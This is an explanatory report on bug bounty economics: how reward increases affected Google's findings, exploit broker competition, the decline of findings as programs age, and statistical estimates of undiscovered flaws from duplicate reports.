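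Wang and colleagues analysed 957 distinct flaws that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They left out flaws from special grants and in-person events, which Google often aims at its best researchers. For comparison, they used two smaller Google programs whose reward tables stayed the same, one covering abuse of Google's services and the other covering open-source software. The payments below are the averages Google actually paid, and the intervals are at the 95% level.

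| Flaws | Per month before | Per month after | Average payment before | Average payment after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the main program | 35.38 | 48.33 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.206 (0.088 to 0.451) |
| Most sensitive tier | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.50 | 5.66 | $5,064 | $11,567 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| All in the two unchanged programs | 14.88 | 16.50 | $1,783 | $3,142 | 0.142 (−0.698 to 1.803) |

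Total findings rose by 12.9 a month, or 37%, while the average payment rose by 177%. This gives an elasticity of 0.206, very close to Sridhar and Ng's figure, although the method and company differ. Besides comparing averages, Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them at the date of the change. The gap was 13.1 flaws a month, but its interval runs from −2.5 to 28.6. They conclude that there is no definitive evidence that the higher payments increased total findings.

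The result for the most sensitive tier is much stronger. The monthly averages correspond to about 6 flaws in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, only six or seven of those 26 flaws would be expected in the last six months. If the finds were independent, the probability of 20 or more by chance would be far less than one in a million. They may not have been independent, since one researcher with a new technique can find several related flaws.

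The elasticity of 7.24 is nevertheless a poor number to apply to other programs. With so few flaws found before the increase, two or three more would have changed it a lot, and the interval is 2.20 to 32.44. The result also depends on the direction of the change, because going from 0.33 to 3.33 flaws is a rise of 900%, but going back is a fall of only 90%. If Google had cut rewards from the new level to the old one, with the same two rates of discovery, the elasticity would have been 1.6.

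Logarithms remove this asymmetry. Findings rose tenfold and average payments 2.24-fold, so the logarithmic elasticity is

ln 10 / ln 2.24 ≈ 2.9.

The figure falls to about 2.0 if the price is taken to be the posted maximum, which a researcher can see before starting work. For all flaws together, the logarithmic elasticity based on average payments is about 0.3. The response in the top tier was still much larger than the overall response, though by a factor of perhaps ten instead of thirty-five.

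Researchers found six flaws in the most sensitive parts of Google's systems in 18 months, then more than three times as many in a third of the time when rewards were higher. Many of the later flaws were probably there already, yet the earlier count could easily have been taken as evidence that few remained. As in Bishop's two-branch example, the earlier record was a poor guide to what researchers would find once effort shifted.

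Google's reviewers rate the severity of an attack separately from the tier of its target. For flaws of high or critical severity, the elasticity was only 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65), not much above the overall figure. The rise in exceptionally good reports may partly come from researchers taking more care to write up flaws they would have reported anyway, since better reports earn bonuses. The reward increase therefore seems to have changed where researchers looked more than how severe their finds were.

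### Who responded to the higher rewards

The additional findings could have come from veterans, who had reported to the program before July 2024, or from newcomers. Veterans found fewer flaws in total after the increase than before it. Some decline is normal because people always leave, and Wang and colleagues saw nothing unusual about the size of this one. Newcomers contributed a larger share of all findings than newcomers had in either the previous six months or the same months of 2023.

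Veterans mattered more for valuable flaws, where they were a primary cause of the increase, apparently because they moved their attention to the better-paid targets. The published shares fit this explanation. Flaws in the third tier, which covers normal Google applications, fell from about 29% of findings to 14%, or from roughly ten a month to seven, while flaws in the two tiers above it increased. Some of the gain in the top two tiers therefore replaced findings in the third.

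The number of newcomers did not rise significantly, but a few of those who came were very productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of researcher. Professionals earn much of their income from bounties and go where the pay is best. Incidental researchers find flaws while using a product or look for them as a hobby, and once the bounty is enough to make writing a report worthwhile, raising it makes little difference to them. Most participants are incidental researchers, which would explain why the overall elasticity is so low. HackerOne's program managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that beginners are the least sensitive to price and the best researchers are the most sensitive.

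Higher rewards can therefore add a lot of search power while hardly changing the number of people. Maillart and colleagues used the number of researchers to explain findings, and that measure would not capture most of the effect. Some of the productive newcomers may have left other companies' programs, since Google was the only large program to raise its rewards in this period. If every company had raised its rewards at once, each would probably have gained less.

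### How well the Google result holds up

The first reason to doubt the overall increase is that it depends on including Cloud flaws. In October 2024 Google moved its cloud products into a separate program, with similar rewards and its own publicity. Wang and colleagues count both programs together, but they also repeated the analysis without Cloud flaws, which left 500 flaws from 266 researchers. The total no longer rose, although the increases in the most sensitive tier and in exceptionally good reports remained. This check is also imperfect, because a large grant in December 2024 drew top researchers away from the rest of the program.

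The average payment is also an imperfect measure of price. In the two programs with unchanged reward tables, it rose by 76%, presumably because the mix of flaws changed or reviewers became more generous. Dividing the 10.8% rise in findings there by that 76% gives an "elasticity" of 0.142, even though Google had not changed the rewards. If the same drift affected the main program, the reward increase itself accounts for rises of about 57% in payments and 23% in findings, and the elasticity is nearer 0.4. Two small programs that cover other software are a weak basis for this correction, but it shows that the figure of 0.206 could easily be off by a factor of two.

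Some of the rise in top-tier flaws could come from a change in how they were classified. The old reward table's most valuable column covered applications that allow the takeover of a Google account. The new table's covers flaws with global impact and applications on a list of top-tier domains. If the new headings made it easier for reviewers to place a flaw in the top tier, the count would rise even if researchers found the same flaws as before. A tenfold increase is probably too large for reclassification alone to explain, and the number of exceptionally good reports also rose.

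Nobody knows how many flaws the software had before and after the change in rewards. Wang and colleagues were unaware of any major change to the systems in scope during 2024, but Google releases new code all the time, and an unusually buggy product would have produced more findings whatever the reward.

The main analysis covers only six months after the increase. Because flaws can take months to find, it may miss part of the response, and it may also reflect a temporary surge. Total findings continued to grow in counts up to September 2025, but flaws in the most sensitive tier and exceptionally good reports seemed to taper off later that year. Wang and colleagues suggest that valuable flaws may have become harder to find after researchers found so many in late 2024. If so, the higher reward drew down a stock of existing flaws, and the tenfold monthly rate could not have lasted. But other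 companies also raised their rewards in 2025 and researchers began using AI tools, either of which could also have contributed to the decline.

### What additional findings cost

At a low elasticity, additional findings are expensive, because the organisation pays the higher reward for every flaw, including those that researchers would have reported anyway. If it pays R for each of Y findings and the elasticity is η, a small increase in the reward costs

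R × (1 + 1/η)

for each additional finding. At an elasticity of 0.2, that is six times the current reward.

Google's increase was large, so the actual averages are a better guide. They imply that payments rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 a month. If the higher rewards caused the whole rise in findings, each additional flaw cost about $11,500, compared with the earlier average of $1,507. The same calculation for the most sensitive tier gives about $17,600 per additional flaw, which may well be a good price for a flaw with global impact. An organisation that wants to know whether its most sensitive systems hold undiscovered flaws would do better to raise only the top rewards than all of them.

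Most programs spend much less. Walshe and Simpson collected public data on 212 HackerOne programs and 99 Bugcrowd programs around the start of 2019. The average HackerOne program spent $230 a day on bounties (interval $126 to $334), or $83,950 a year, and received 156 valid reports for it, at about $540 each. Spending varied widely. The media company Oath spent almost $1 million a year, while the delivery company Postmates spent $26,124 on 75 flaws in the week after its program launched.

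Walshe and Simpson compare the average cost of a program with the first-year cost of an additional software engineer in London, which they put at $65,133. The average program costs more than one engineer and less than two, but they have no figure for how many flaws an engineer would find or prevent. Sridhar and Ng point out that the estimate of a program's cost leaves out platform fees, program management and the staff time spent sifting through reports.

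Walshe and Simpson probably overestimate the number of severe findings. They apply the 8.5% share of critical flaws among disclosed reports to all 156 reports, and expect 13 critical flaws a year. At the average payment of $7,924, these alone would cost about $103,000, more than the average program spends in total. The disclosed reports must be more severe than the rest, or come from programs that pay unusually well, so 13 is not a reliable estimate for a typical program.

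### Exploit brokers as rival buyers

Companies called exploit brokers compete with bounty programs for flaws. They buy exploits (working attack code) for flaws unknown to the software's maker and, according to SecurityWeek, resell them to government agencies or private organisations without telling the maker. A sale to a broker therefore doesn't appear in the bounty program's record, and the flaw stays open.

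Brokers advertise much higher prices for the most valuable exploits than bounty programs do. According to the news site ForkLog, Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers up to $7 million for an attack that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner and up to $5 million for one on Android. Apple raised its own reward for such an attack to $2 million in October 2025 (Schneier, 2025, *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*). Google's record reward in 2022 was $605,000 for a chain of five Android flaws, and it paid about $17 million for all flaws in 2025.

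Advertised prices are weak evidence of what brokers pay. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) grades price information by its source. It treats brokers' price lists only as offers and ranks them as much weaker evidence than leaked invoices or official disclosures. The Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million in 2023. According to *Рынок 0-day уязвимостей*, an article on the minor Russian site miner-world.ru, one supplier sold it eight stolen exploits for $1.3 million, or about $160,000 each. The sale took place before the United States imposed sanctions on the broker in February 2026. Stolen exploits may sell for less than original research, but the gap between offer and payment is still very large.

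Brokers also want only reliable attacks on widely used products, which often combine several flaws. Even among these, prices vary. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, a survey of public price lists from early 2026, reports much lower prices for flaws in edge devices (equipment such as firewalls that connects a network to the internet) than for other exploits. A researcher with an ordinary flaw in one company's website has little to offer a broker. So rival buyers are a minor problem for the total count in most bounty programs, but a serious one for the count of the most severe flaws in phones, browsers and operating systems. In those products, a low number of severe reports may mean that few people can find such flaws, or that the people who can find them sell elsewhere.

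Prices in criminal markets go somewhat lower. The Russian security company BI.ZONE says that unknown flaws in corporate equipment start at $50,000, while attacks on known flaws in web applications cost $500 to $10,000, according to CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026). BI.ZONE also examined underground adverts from January to October 2026 for exploits of supposedly unknown flaws. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that BI.ZONE could check 70% of the adverts against public sources, and that 77% of those still had no matching public description by November. This is consistent with a substantial number of finds never reaching a bounty program or the software's maker, but some adverts may be fraudulent, and vague ones are hard to match with later descriptions.

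Bounty records may contain indirect signs of such sales. In Sridhar and Ng's data, financial companies receive about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than otherwise similar companies in other sectors, although the paper is inconsistent about how strong the statistical evidence for this difference is. One explanation they consider is that criminals can easily turn flaws in financial systems into money, so fewer finders report them. Financial companies may also have better security. Report counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for how many flaws remain.

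Rival buyers also make elasticity harder to interpret. A higher bounty may persuade someone to report a flaw that they would otherwise have sold or kept, so reports can rise without any new discovery. This still improves security, because the organisation can now repair the flaw, but it is not evidence of how much more a larger or better-paid crowd could find. A record that dates each flaw by its report cannot be used to separate new discoveries from flaws that were found earlier and reported only after the bounty rose.

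## Tracking severe findings over the life of a program

Valid reports usually arrive fastest soon after a bounty program opens and then slow down. The slowdown can happen because few flaws remain or because researchers have moved on. Severe flaws are harder to track than the total because there are fewer of them and many records don't give severity by date.

### The decline after launch

Maillart and colleagues followed their 35 HackerOne programs week by week, starting from each program's first bounty. They scaled the weekly counts to compare programs of different sizes, then took the median across programs. The medians fall roughly as t^(−0.40), where t is the number of weeks since launch. The fit is moderate (R² = 0.79). A label in the paper's figure gives a different exponent, −0.34.

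If weekly findings fall as t^(−0.40), the cumulative total grows as t^0.6. The table applies this growth rate to a program that follows the curve exactly.

| Weeks since launch | Weekly findings (week 1 = 100) | Cumulative findings (first year = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57 | 21 |
| 16 | 33 | 49 |
| 52 | 21 | 100 |
| 104 | 16 | 152 |

Half of the first year's findings arrive by about week 16 (52 × 0.5^(1/0.6)), or week 18 with the exponent of −0.34. Every doubling of the program's age raises the total by 52%, so the second year adds about half as many findings as the first, and the total never levels off. Software that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws, so the curve must eventually stop fitting it. The data cover little more than two years, which is too short a period to show when.

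This slow decline is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that a peak within weeks of launch accounts for most discoveries. On the fitted curve, the first four weeks contain only a fifth of the first year's findings, and the first eight weeks a third. The two descriptions could both be true if many of the programs were young, since a program that was 12 weeks old when the data ended would have half of its findings in the first four weeks. A median also gives little weight to the few programs with exceptionally large launches. For a program that has run for a year or more, though, the curve gives no reason to expect that most of the findings came in the first few weeks.

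Individual programs can differ considerably from the median. Twitter's program had an almost constant rate of discovery, while the rate for VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after its program launched. Maillart and colleagues mention marketing, media exposure and changes to the program as possible reasons, but they had no specific information about either case.

The decline is also much slower than the one-over-time law for software testing predicts. Under that law, the weekly count after a year would be about 2% of the first week's, compared with 21% on the fitted curve. A gradual loss of searchers would not explain the difference, because the law still gives a 1/t decline if the total effort so far grows as any power of time. Maillart and colleagues suggest that people put off tasks and draw each other into a program, which spreads out the findings. New code and a growing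 number of researchers on the platform could have the same effect.

### Four causes of a decline

A falling count can have at least four causes, each with different implications for the flaws that remain.

| Cause | Flaws that remain | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have found most flaws within their reach | Fewer, at least of the kinds this crowd can find | Fewer finds per hour of search, and a larger share of rediscoveries |
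| Researchers have left for other programs | As many as before | Fewer people submitting anything, including invalid reports |
| Rewards have become less attractive | As many as before | A change in the count after this program or a rival changes its rewards |
| Developers are adding less new code | Old flaws may be as numerous as before | Fewer finds in new code, with a steady rate in old code |

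Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, but the organisation often can. Google, for example, knows how many people submit a first report each month, including those who never find a product bug. Wang and colleagues report that the vast majority of newcomers never do. A drop in the number of newcomers would suggest a loss of interest, while a steady number with fewer successes would suggest that the easy flaws had gone.

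The share of rediscoveries is harder to interpret. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) reports that rediscoveries in Chrome and Android cluster soon after the first report, so a program with few new finds may also have few recent flaws for anyone to rediscover.

Rule changes can also cause a decline. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) introduced a requirement that reports include simple, reproducible test cases to earn a bounty. If Mozilla pays for fewer reports after the change, part of the decline may be reports it would have accepted under the old rules. Anyone comparing the years before and after would need to apply the same standard to both.

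### Researchers who move to newer programs

Maillart and colleagues tested the second cause, departures to other programs, with a regression on the number of reports each program received in a month. The regression included the number of programs launched that month, the existing program's age, its average bounty and the popularity of the organisation's website. In the two simpler versions, each additional launch was associated with 1.2 to 1.4 fewer monthly reports for every existing program. They also found weak evidence that launches with higher bounties drew away more reports.

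Maillart and colleagues expected older programs to lose the most, because researchers would already have taken their easy flaws. In the other two versions, which let the effect vary with age, the estimated loss was instead largest for young programs and reached zero at about 16 months in one version and 22 in the other. They suggest this may be because the analysis used absolute numbers. A program that receives three reports a month can lose only a few, even if half of its researchers leave. Because the formula is a straight line, it also implies that launches help programs older than this, which is probably an artifact.

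The regression has 1,212 monthly observations. The 35 programs behind the decay curve could have supplied at most 945 between December 2013 and February 2016, so the regression must use a larger sample, and the two results may not describe the same programs.

Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect of new programs on valid reports in their preferred regressions, which used data breaches as an instrument for launches. They were concerned that companies might join HackerOne because existing programs were receiving many reports. Their ordinary regression did find a significant effect, with 0.04 fewer valid reports a month for each additional launch. With the instrument, the estimated loss grew to 0.07 reports, or 0.15 with program baselines, but the uncertainty grew much more.

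Their concern about reverse causality does not undermine the earlier finding. If busy programs attract new clients, launches and reports will tend to rise together, making any loss of reports harder to see. Correcting for this should make the estimated effect of launches more negative, and Sridhar and Ng's own estimates moved in that direction.

The effect could also be large even though the result is not significant. In the version with program baselines, the 95% interval for one launch runs from a loss of about 0.46 reports to a gain of 0.17. In a month with ten launches, the range is from a loss of 4.6 reports to a gain of 1.7, while the median program receives only four reports. Sridhar and Ng rule out a loss as large as 1.2 reports per launch in their sample. But that sample includes private programs, which they think have a more stable group of researchers, and they count only valid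 reports, while Maillart and colleagues count all reports.

So researchers probably leave for newer programs, or at least they did among public programs in HackerOne's early years. It is unclear how much this reduces a mature program's findings. An organisation whose count of severe findings falls just after a rival program launches has good reason to suspect departures before concluding that no flaws are left to find.

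### The effect of a program's age

The same two studies also estimated how reports change as a program gets older, and the results depend heavily on which programs they compare. Sridhar and Ng's main estimates were:

| Regression | Change in valid reports per month of age | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.022 | 0.02 |
| With instrumental variables | −0.021 | 0.02 |
| With instrumental variables and program baselines | −0.128 | 0.05 |

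Only the last is statistically significant. It implies that a program at the 75th percentile of age receives 2.56 fewer reports a month than one at the 25th, so the two must differ in age by about 20 months. Without the program baselines, the same age gap corresponds to about 0.4 fewer reports, and the data are compatible with no decline.

The versions without baselines compare old programs with young ones. Companies that joined HackerOne in 2014 may differ from those that joined in 2019 in ways that the regression does not measure. If the early clients had larger systems with more flaws, their reports could have declined for years and still be as numerous as those of newer clients. The version with baselines removes any such fixed difference, so it is the better test of whether a program receives fewer reports as it ages.

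However, it cannot separate a program's age from the calendar. Every program gets a month older each month, so anything that changes steadily across the platform, such as the number of programs competing for researchers' time, looks like an effect of age. Sridhar and Ng control for the number of programs launched each month, but not for the total number already open. Some of their age effect may therefore come from a loss of researchers that they could not detect directly.

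Growth in scope could bias the estimate the other way. A company that adds products to its program also adds flaws for researchers to find, so the number of reports may hold steady while the original products yield fewer. Sridhar and Ng had no reliable measure of scope and say their estimate of the age effect may therefore be too small.

Sridhar's 2019 thesis, an earlier version of this work, came to the opposite conclusion on both questions. According to its abstract, new programs do reduce the reports to existing ones, but he could not confirm that programs receive fewer reports as they age. The ordinary regression in the later article shows the same pattern, with a significant effect of new programs but not of age. That may be a coincidence, since the thesis also used instrumental variables, and the article's data run to January 2020, eight months after the thesis appeared. Because two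 analyses of the same platform's records, published within two years of each other, disagree on both questions, neither is strong evidence on its own.

Maillart and colleagues' regressions are similarly sensitive. A program's age has no significant effect in their two simpler versions. It becomes strongly significant once they let the effect of launches vary with age, with 3.3 to 3.8 fewer reports for each additional month. Those figures apply to months when no new programs launch, and the decline is smaller in months with many launches.

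### A decline in unchanged code

Dating each flaw by when it entered the software removes one of the four causes. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) did this for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. OpenBSD had no bounty program, but its developers kept a record of every change to the source code, so Ozment and Schechter could count the flaws already present in version 2.3, released in May 1998, separately from those introduced later.

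"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" examined 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already in the first version studied. At the end of the period, at least 61% of the code was unchanged from that version. Reports of flaws dating from that version fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. This fall can't be due to developers writing less new code, because the count excludes flaws in new code.

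The decline took years to show. Half of the reported original flaws took more than 2.6 years to find, and the true median is probably longer because others may still have been undiscovered. The paper's counts by release period were 22 reports in the first 18 months and 29 in the next 18, so an observer after three years would have seen no decline. A standard trend test first gave evidence of a decline after four years, and the trend became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth.

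Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven models of software reliability. Only one passed their tests of fit and prediction. In that model, the rate of discovery falls slowly and the total grows logarithmically. It put the expected gap between reports at about 20 days at the start and 42 at the end. The exponential models, which would imply that the flaws were running out quickly, did not fit.

Even in this careful count, two other factors could have contributed to the fall. Nobody measured search effort, which may have dropped as researchers lost interest in old code. The authors also counted closely related flaws as one if researchers identified them within a few days of each other, and did the same with some bundles of fixes from outside suppliers. They warn that the bundling could make the flaws appear to run out faster than they did.

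Other evidence on whether discovery slows is mixed. An earlier study by Eric Rescorla, which Ozment and Schechter set out to check, found no convincing decline in three of four operating systems. His data did not reliably show when each flaw had entered the software, so flaws in new code could have hidden a decline in old code. *Software Security Economics* examined three software systems and found no evidence of the decline in vulnerabilities fixed over time that diminishing returns would predict. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) concluded from a decade of data that factors outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality does.

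Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD series to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities, 114 of them from after the earlier study. That is about 20 a year up to 2005 and 8 a year afterwards, although developers kept adding code. They conclude that both OpenBSD and Firefox became less vulnerable with time, but that newer code was not necessarily safer than older code. Part of the improvement may come from the method, which counts the flaws that people later found in each release. A release from 2019 had only about a year for its flaws to be found.

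### Whether later flaws are more severe

The studies of decline mostly count every flaw equally. Maillart and colleagues' data include payments, which give some evidence of value. A program's total payments grow as k^1.27, where k is the number of findings so far. The average payment therefore grows as k^0.27, and the hundredth finding earns about 1.9 times as much as the tenth.

Combining this with the decay curve gives a rough estimate that, between week 4 and week 52, weekly findings would fall by 64% and weekly payments by 46%, while the average payment would rise by about half. If payments tracked severity, the more serious flaws would also be declining, but more slowly than the total. The average payment can rise without severe flaws becoming more frequent. Suppose a program receives 20 reports a week at launch and 4 a week a year later, with one severe flaw every two weeks throughout.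 The severe share of reports would rise from 2.5% to 12.5%.

The payment curve could also rise without any program receiving more valuable reports. It averages over the programs that reach a given number of findings, and small programs drop out along the way. For example, one program might pay $200 for each of 20 flaws and another $1,000 for each of 200. At the 20th finding, the two have paid $12,000 on average. At the 200th, only the second program remains, and it has paid $200,000. The exponent between those points is 1.22, close to the published 1.27, yet neither program raised its payments or received reports of more severe flaws. Organisations with many findings are often large companies that can afford higher rewards, so some effect of this kind is likely.

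Payments within one program are a better but still imperfect guide to severity. Sridhar and Ng report that HackerOne has found that bounties rise as a program ages. This may be because later flaws are more severe, or because clients raise rewards to keep researchers interested as easy finds run out.

Payments at Google rose much more than severity did, so someone who saw only the payments would have wrongly concluded that the flaws had become far more serious. After Google increased its rewards in July 2024, the average payment was more than two and a half times as high as before. Based on Wang and colleagues' figures, the share of flaws with high or critical severity went from about 28% to 33%, a change that chance could easily explain.

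Fixed rewards can lead to the opposite error, in which average payments hide a real change in severity. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) describes Firefox's program as paying fixed amounts, while Chrome's combined low expected payments with the possibility of high ones. Firefox's average payment would have stayed flat however much the severity of its eligible flaws changed.

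### Severity by date

Google's program provides the most useful recent series, which shows that researchers keep finding severe flaws late in the life of a large program. Before the reward increase, they were finding about ten flaws of high or critical severity a month. The program was at least ten years old by then, because its reward table had hardly changed since 2013. After the increase, they found nearly 16 a month. The difference between the two averages is statistically significant, but the estimated jump at the date of the change is not.

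It is less clear whether researchers find severe flaws later than minor ones. Wang and colleagues' data begin in January 2023, so they don't cover the program's first months. The monthly counts also don't separate flaws that had been in the software for years from those in recent releases. A constant rate of severe findings could mean that researchers are slowly working through a large stock of old flaws, or that new code adds severe flaws as fast as researchers find them.

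Sridhar and Ng say that severe flaws often take researchers longer to find, so more of them would be found late in a program. This is plausible for an attack that combines several weaknesses or requires detailed knowledge of the system. But some severe flaws are easy to find, such as an administrator's page left open to the public, and researchers will probably report those in the first few days.

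Browser data show large differences in severity between products but less about timing. Finifter and colleagues found that over three years Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Firefox had far more critical flaws, which they attribute to the browsers' different architectures. The three-year totals don't show whether the critical flaws arrived at a steady rate or all came in the first month.

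Those 501 and 190 bounties are also weak evidence of the mix of severity, because programs differ in what they pay for. Under the current rules in Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program*, a flaw must typically be rated high or critical to earn a bounty. Mozilla's bounty count is therefore close to a count of severe flaws, unlike the count from a program that pays for minor ones. Likewise, if a program stops paying for low-severity flaws in its third year, its total falls and its average severity rises, even if researchers find exactly what they found before.

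Ozment and Schechter did not rate the severity of OpenBSD's flaws because they had no unbiased way to do it. They also point out that the harm a flaw can do changes over time. OpenBSD's developers added tools that guard the stack (an area of working memory) and randomise where data are stored, which makes many flaws less harmful without removing them. A rating from 1999 may therefore be too high for the same flaw in 2005, and a fall in severe reports might reflect better defences around the flaws that remain.

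Shi and colleagues did use severity scores, but pooled them across the whole period, and found that OpenBSD and Firefox had similar proportions of medium- and high-impact flaws. Their work shows how patchy such scores are over a long series. The scores come from the standard public catalogue, which had no entry for 136 of the 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities. The scoring system also changed in 2016, so they had to use the older version throughout to keep scores comparable across years.

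Small numbers also make a trend in severe findings hard to detect. Ozment and Schechter's study had 86 dated reports, 58 in the first half and 28 in the second, which was enough to show that the fall was unlikely to be chance. If one in ten of those flaws had been severe, the count of severe flaws would have fallen from about six to three. When the underlying rate is constant, a split at least that uneven in the same direction happens by chance a quarter of the time.

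The same calculation shows which programs could detect a trend in their severe findings. At Google's earlier rate of ten severe flaws a month, a drop to five would be distinguishable from chance after about three months. A smaller program whose rate fell from four critical flaws a year to two would need about six years of records before the change and six years after it.

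## Estimating what the crowd has not found

Duplicate reports in a bounty program provide evidence about the flaws that nobody has reported. If independent searchers keep finding the same flaws, few equally easy ones can remain, because searchers would have found some of those instead. The crowd has probably found only a small part of the total if almost every report describes a new flaw. Statisticians have several formulas for turning this reasoning into numerical estimates.

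### Two groups and their overlap

Capture-recapture began as a way to count wild animals. Suppose that two groups search the same system independently. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 6 flaws are on both lists. The second group therefore found 6 of the 40 flaws known to the first, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all the flaws in the system, its 30 finds imply a total of 200. In general,

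N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each group found and m is the number they have in common. Together the groups know of 40 + 30 − 6 = 64 flaws, so about 136 remain. An overlap this small makes the estimate imprecise. With 4 flaws in common the total would have been 300, and with 9 it would have been 133.

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. When some are much easier than others, both groups tend to find the easy ones, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. In the example system from the detection model, which has 10 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, two groups of 50 searchers would each find about 11.7 flaws, with 8.6 in common. The formula would then give an estimated total of 16 flaws instead of 110. With two groups of 500, the estimate would be 69.

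Groups with different skills cause the opposite error. If software has 100 flaws, half in memory handling and half in access rules, one group might find 60% of the memory flaws and 10% of the access flaws, while a second group does the reverse. Each finds 35, they share only 6, and the formula gives 204, about twice the true number. Flaws that neither group has the skill to find don't affect the counts, so no estimate based on overlap can include them.

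### Flaws with one finder or two

A bounty program rarely has two separate groups, but it can count how many people reported each flaw. Suppose it receives 100 reports, including duplicates:

| Reports per flaw | Flaws | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 63 | 100 |

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw by dividing the number of flaws reported exactly once by the total number of reports, here 40/100, or 40%. The reasoning is that any of the 100 reports could have arrived last, and the last report would have been new only if no other report described the same flaw, which is true of 40 of them.

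Chao's lower bound estimates how many flaws nobody has found. If f₁ flaws have one finder and f₂ have two, the number still unseen is at least about

f₁² / (2f₂).

In the example this is 40²/(2 × 15), or about 53, so the system contains at least about 116 flaws. On average, the formula gives the actual number if all flaws are equally easy to find, and too low a number if they are not.

The true number of flaws can be far higher than Chao's bound. In the system with 10 easy and 100 hard flaws, the bound calculated from average counts would be about 15 after fifty searchers. After a thousand searchers it would be 110, the correct total, because the flaws that still had few finders would all be equally hard. The Good-Turing estimate would then be only 5.5%, so nearly 95 of every 100 finds would be duplicates, mostly of the 10 easy flaws, even though 61 flaws remained undiscovered. A high share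 of duplicates is therefore weak evidence that few flaws are left, although it does show that the next report will probably be a repeat.

### How repairs, pay and tools distort the counts

These formulas require that a flaw stays open for others to find and that everyone who finds it reports it, but bounty programs meet neither condition. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted rediscoveries in four software projects and noted that people have little reason to report a flaw once it is public. They could therefore observe rediscoveries only between the first report and the patch. Someone affiliated with OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told them that period may be as short as seven days in open-source projects.

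In the Chrome data, 195 of the 1,798 flaws of high or critical severity had at least one duplicate, and about a fifth of those had more than one. That leaves 1,603 flaws with a single finder and about 156 with two. Chao's formula would then give a lower bound of more than 8,000 unseen flaws. That bound is not credible, because many of the 1,603 might have had a second finder if Google had left them open for longer, and because the data cover nine years in which developers kept changing the code.

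Unpaid duplicates also make the estimate too high. A researcher who suspects that someone else has already reported a flaw has no reason to write it up. Organisations don't always record the duplicates they do receive, either. Two teams independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

Shared tools lower the estimate. Two people who run the same fuzzer may find the same crash, and their overlap is then weak evidence of how easy the flaw is to find by other methods. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005), a study of Microsoft flaws, lists similar tools among the likely reasons for rediscovery. Another is the discovery of a new class of flaw, which sends many people looking for the same thing at once.

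Some apparent rediscoveries involve only one finder. In Chromium's tracker, Google's automated testing system ClusterFuzz filed duplicates of its own reports. Herr and colleagues counted these in the first version of their paper and removed them in the revision. They also adopted stricter rules for what counted as a rediscovery, which lowered the rediscovery rate for Firefox from 17.1% to 14.0%. They still count a flaw that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider found, since attackers can use fuzzers too.

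An organisation could avoid most of these problems by giving two groups the same unchanged version for the same few weeks, paying each group for every flaw it finds, and delaying repairs until both finish. Leaving known flaws open is dangerous in a live product, so an unreleased version would be a better target.

### Rediscovery in Chromium and Firefox

Atefi and colleagues have the largest set of rediscoveries. They collected 25,358 valid reports for Chromium from September 2008 to September 2022, of which 3,905 were duplicates. For Firefox, they collected 6,066 from January 2012 to September 2022, of which 1,262 were duplicates. They then calculated the share of flaws that more than one person had reported, separately for stable releases, which ordinary users run, and development releases, which mainly testers use.

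| | Share rediscovered | External reporters | Average days to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 8.63% | 1,297 | 81 |
| Chromium, development | 4.26% | 198 | 12 |
| Firefox, stable | 9.27% | 413 | 74 |
| Firefox, development | 12.37% | 285 | 103 |

They conclude that flaws are harder to find in stable releases because testing has already removed many of the easy ones. The Chromium figures support this after accounting for the time to patch. Flaws in development releases were rediscovered at half the rate of those in stable releases, but they were patched in less than a sixth of the time and had less than a sixth of the outside reporters. In Firefox, flaws in development releases had a higher rediscovery rate, but they also stayed open longer, which could explain much of the difference. For both browsers, the counts of reporters exclude internal staff and people who searched but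 found nothing.

The chance of rediscovery was highest in the first few days after a report, then fell quickly, followed by a long tail. Patching explains part of this decline, since developers fixed 20% of flaws within five days. But Atefi and colleagues found the early decline even among flaws that were still open. They infer that a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. A mixture of easy and hard flaws would produce this pattern, because the flaws that nobody has rediscovered after a month are mostly the hard ones.

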